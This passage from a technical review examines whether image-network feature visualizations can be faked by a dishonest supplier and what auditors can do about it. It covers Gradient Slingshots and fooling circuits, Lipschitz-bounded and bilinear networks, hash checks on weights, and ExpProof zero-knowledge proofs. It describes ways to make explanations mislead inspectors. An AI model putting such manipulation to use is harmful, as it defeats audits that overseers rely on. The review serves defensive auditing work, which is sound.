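### Whether the worst case matters

These theorems describe the worst case. For every rule there is a function on which it does badly, but ordinary training might rarely produce such functions. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their proofs don't depend on strange examples that training would never produce, because the functions they use are very simple and many similar ones would work equally well. They say they don't know how often training produces such functions and leave this as an open problem.

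Experiments with people also seem to contradict the theorems, because participants who see visualizations can predict activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues answer that a person's way of interpreting visualizations may work for some units but fail for others with the same visualizations. They know of no way to tell in advance which units it will work for.

The theorems also concern only a rule's error on its worst image. In the one-pixel example, a rule that guesses halfway between the two functions is off by 0.15 on average, while the midpoint guess is off by 0.425, so knowing that a unit is monotonic can help with most images. This isn't guaranteed if we know only that the unit is part of a neural network, because a network could output nearly 0 everywhere except a narrow peak at 0.8, or nearly 1 except a narrow dip at 0.2.

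The worst case matters more in an audit than in ordinary research, because a supplier with something to hide can choose the function. However, the theorems assume the viewer has only the two images and their activations. An auditor who has the weights can also measure the unit's response to as many photographs as they like.

### Robust and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Adversarial training tends to lower a network's Lipschitz constant, but it did not protect the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues tested. The fooling circuit's classifier still recognized that network's visualizations, and silent units still falsified them while reducing accuracy only from 63.924 to 63.784 percent.

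This result doesn't show that a stricter constraint would fail. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. The added parts also weren't adversarially trained, and the paper reports the altered network's accuracy but not its robustness.

Engineers can also build the limit into the network, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network can't either, so its constant is at most 1. For ordinary networks, the product is too large to be of much use. For example, if each of fifty layers can double a distance, the limit is about 10¹⁵.

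An auditor with the weights can calculate the limit without trusting the supplier, but needs sound software. Brau and colleagues warn that one common method approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early makes the network look more stable than it is. They also describe a flawed program that certified 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits as safe from changes up to a certain size, although adversarial examples existed within that size.

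Attention, the main component of transformers, has no Lipschitz constant. Engineers can replace it with a substitute that has one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks. This matters because many of the image models an auditor might want to inspect, including versions of CLIP, are transformers.

The most direct evidence on visualizations comes from *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022), which compares a ResNet-50 trained with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to an ordinary one. In its examples, the ordinary network's visualizations are noisy, while the bounded network's are recognizable as a goldfish, a butterfly and a jellyfish.

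They attribute the clearer gradients partly to how they trained the network. They prove that, for an ideal network with two classes, following the gradient leads from an image in one class towards a matching image in the other. A supplier who used a different training objective would not necessarily get clearer gradients. The constraint also reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 67 percent, compared with 75 percent for the ordinary network, and made training take three to six times as long. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy to 70 percent.

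Serrurier and colleagues did not try to manipulate the visualizations, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that a limit of 1 would prevent manipulation. The limit applies to each unit of distance, and synthetic images can be very far from photographs. Two images with 150,528 pixel values that each differ by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, are about 97 apart, so a unit's activation could differ by as much as 97 between them. By contrast, in an example from Brau and colleagues, the guarantee for a small colour photograph extended only to a distance of about 0.24, or roughly one brightness step per pixel value.

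Some bounded designs can also approximate any single-output function that stays within the limit, including functions that behave differently on photographs and on distant synthetic images, much like the function in Lemma 2. The limit alone therefore doesn't rule out such a network, though a supplier may not be able to train one and keep it accurate.

More recent work suggests that bounded networks don't always respond to images as people do. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a bounded classifier whose output on handwritten digits changed only when the digits became hard for people to recognize. On two collections of colour photographs, its output could change even when people would still have recognized the object.

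### Limiting size and curvature

Limiting a network's size increases the accuracy it loses to Gradient Slingshots. Of the 16 networks that Bareeva and colleagues attacked, the four narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points of accuracy, and the four widest lost 2 to 5. In a separate test on a ResNet-18, they tried ten false pictures for the gondola unit. The closest match was a bird on water with an outline like a gondola's, perhaps because the unit already responded to similar shapes. A small network may therefore restrict which pictures a supplier can use, but customers usually want large networks because they are more accurate.

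Another idea is to make units more linear, so that a search for the maximum follows a straighter path. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training networks this way because they found a weak, preliminary link between straighter early paths and how well people understood units. Even if such training made units easier to understand, that would not show the networks were harder to manipulate.

### Pictures taken directly from the weights

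Some networks have a structure that makes the search unnecessary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. For example, a unit with two inputs might calculate

(p + q)(p − q) = p² − q²

The right-hand side describes the unit as two separate patterns. The first consists only of p and raises the output, and the second consists only of q and lowers it. With more inputs, a standard calculation called eigendecomposition finds the patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, along with their strengths λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For an input x, the output is

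λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

In a small image classifier, each pattern can be displayed as a picture. The full set of patterns and strengths determines the output for every possible image, unlike the single maximum and minimum in Theorem 1. Displaying the patterns involves no starting image or search path for a supplier to exploit, and any change in how the layer responds to synthetic images must change the patterns or their strengths.

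Pearce and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For the digit 5, the strongest patterns showed parts of the digit, such as its top stroke. Keeping only a few of the 512 patterns for each digit reduced accuracy by 0.01 percent.

They also trained a network on a puzzle from an earlier contest, in which the correct label depended on an image's similarity to one particular handwritten 1 or to its negative. The strongest pattern directly revealed that handwritten 1. Earlier researchers had solved the puzzle for a different kind of network, but had needed several methods and the original dataset.

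An auditor who looked at only a few patterns could still miss behaviour that a supplier spread across many weak ones. The method is also harder to apply to deep networks, where the patterns in later layers combine the outputs of earlier layers instead of pixels.

Two follow-ups extend the idea. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) finds similar patterns with a different kind of unit, again on digits and clothing. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a deeper network that people can interpret from its weights. Nobody appears to have tested whether a supplier could make any of these networks produce misleading pictures.

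### Checking where the weights came from

If a supplier claims to use a public network unchanged, an auditor can check this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. If the method is secure, finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. The auditor should calculate the hash of the delivered weights and get the reference hash from the network's publisher, not the supplier.

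A matching hash shows that the weights are the ones the publisher released, which rules out any later fine-tuning attack. Bareeva and colleagues altered a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so comparing hashes would have revealed the change. But the publisher could have manipulated the network before releasing it. A supplier could also run genuine weights with altered code, so the auditor needs a trusted copy of the architecture as well.

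A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. The auditor can load both files and compare the weights directly. Even if the weights differ, the supplier may have fine-tuned the network for a legitimate reason. The auditor can then use the original to compare the unit's visualization and top-activating images before and after the change.

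Hashes don't help if the supplier trained the network privately and nobody else has a trusted copy. In that case, the auditor can repeat the training using the supplier's declared code and data, or watch the supplier do it. If everyone then uses the resulting weights, the supplier can't secretly fine-tune them.

Retraining is harder to use for checking weights that the supplier has already delivered. Training involves random choices, so two honest runs usually produce different weights, and a hidden unit in one network may have no counterpart in the other. Output units are easier to compare because they have the same labels. Bilinear networks might also be easier to compare. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same small network several times, the strongest patterns had an average similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, where 1 means identical.

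The declared training procedure could itself contain the manipulation. A supplier could add a term that rewards a false explanation to the training objective. Anyone who repeated the procedure would then reproduce the attack, so someone also has to examine the code and the data.

### Cryptographic proofs of an explanation

A supplier may refuse to share the weights. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that rejects a loan application and must explain why, but keeps its model secret. The bank could make the decision with one model and calculate the explanation from another, or choose settings that produce a harmless-looking explanation.

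Under ExpProof, the bank first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The bank can't later switch to other weights that match the string. When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The customer can use the proof to check that the bank calculated the explanation from the committed weights using the agreed method, but the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

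LIME explains a bank model's decision about a customer by testing the model on random variations of the customer's data and fitting a simple formula to the results. A dishonest bank might try many sets of random variations and keep the one that produces the most flattering explanation. To prevent this, the bank commits to one random number in advance, the customer supplies another, and the two together determine the variations. The same technique could stop a supplier from choosing a convenient random starting point for a feature visualization.

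In tests with 300 variations, the bank needed up to about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. But the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each and at most 23 inputs, so they had fewer than 1,000 weights. A proof for a feature visualization of ResNet-50 would have to cover hundreds of optimization steps through a network with about 25 million weights.

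Yadav and colleagues prove that LIME's formula is close to the best possible one, which takes less work than proving every step of the search for it. This shortcut has no obvious equivalent for feature visualization, because nobody has an efficient way to show that an image activates a unit in a large network as strongly as possible. Proving only that the image activates the unit strongly would be much easier, but the false picture of a manipulated unit also activates it strongly.

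An auditor who has the weights doesn't need such a proof, because they can make the visualization themselves. The commitment could be useful after the audit, though, to show that the supplier is still using the network that the auditor inspected.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't prevent a supplier from training the model to give harmless-looking explanations. If a supplier used Gradient Slingshots to make a rifle detector's visualization show a penguin, the proof would still be valid, because the penguin did come from the committed weights and the agreed method. They say preventing this requires a zero-knowledge proof of training, which would show that the weights came from a specified procedure. As with supervised retraining, someone would still have to check that the procedure didn't include such manipulation.

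Even an honest procedure can produce a misleading picture, as the low path-similarity scores that Geirhos and colleagues found in an unmanipulated Inception-V1 suggest.
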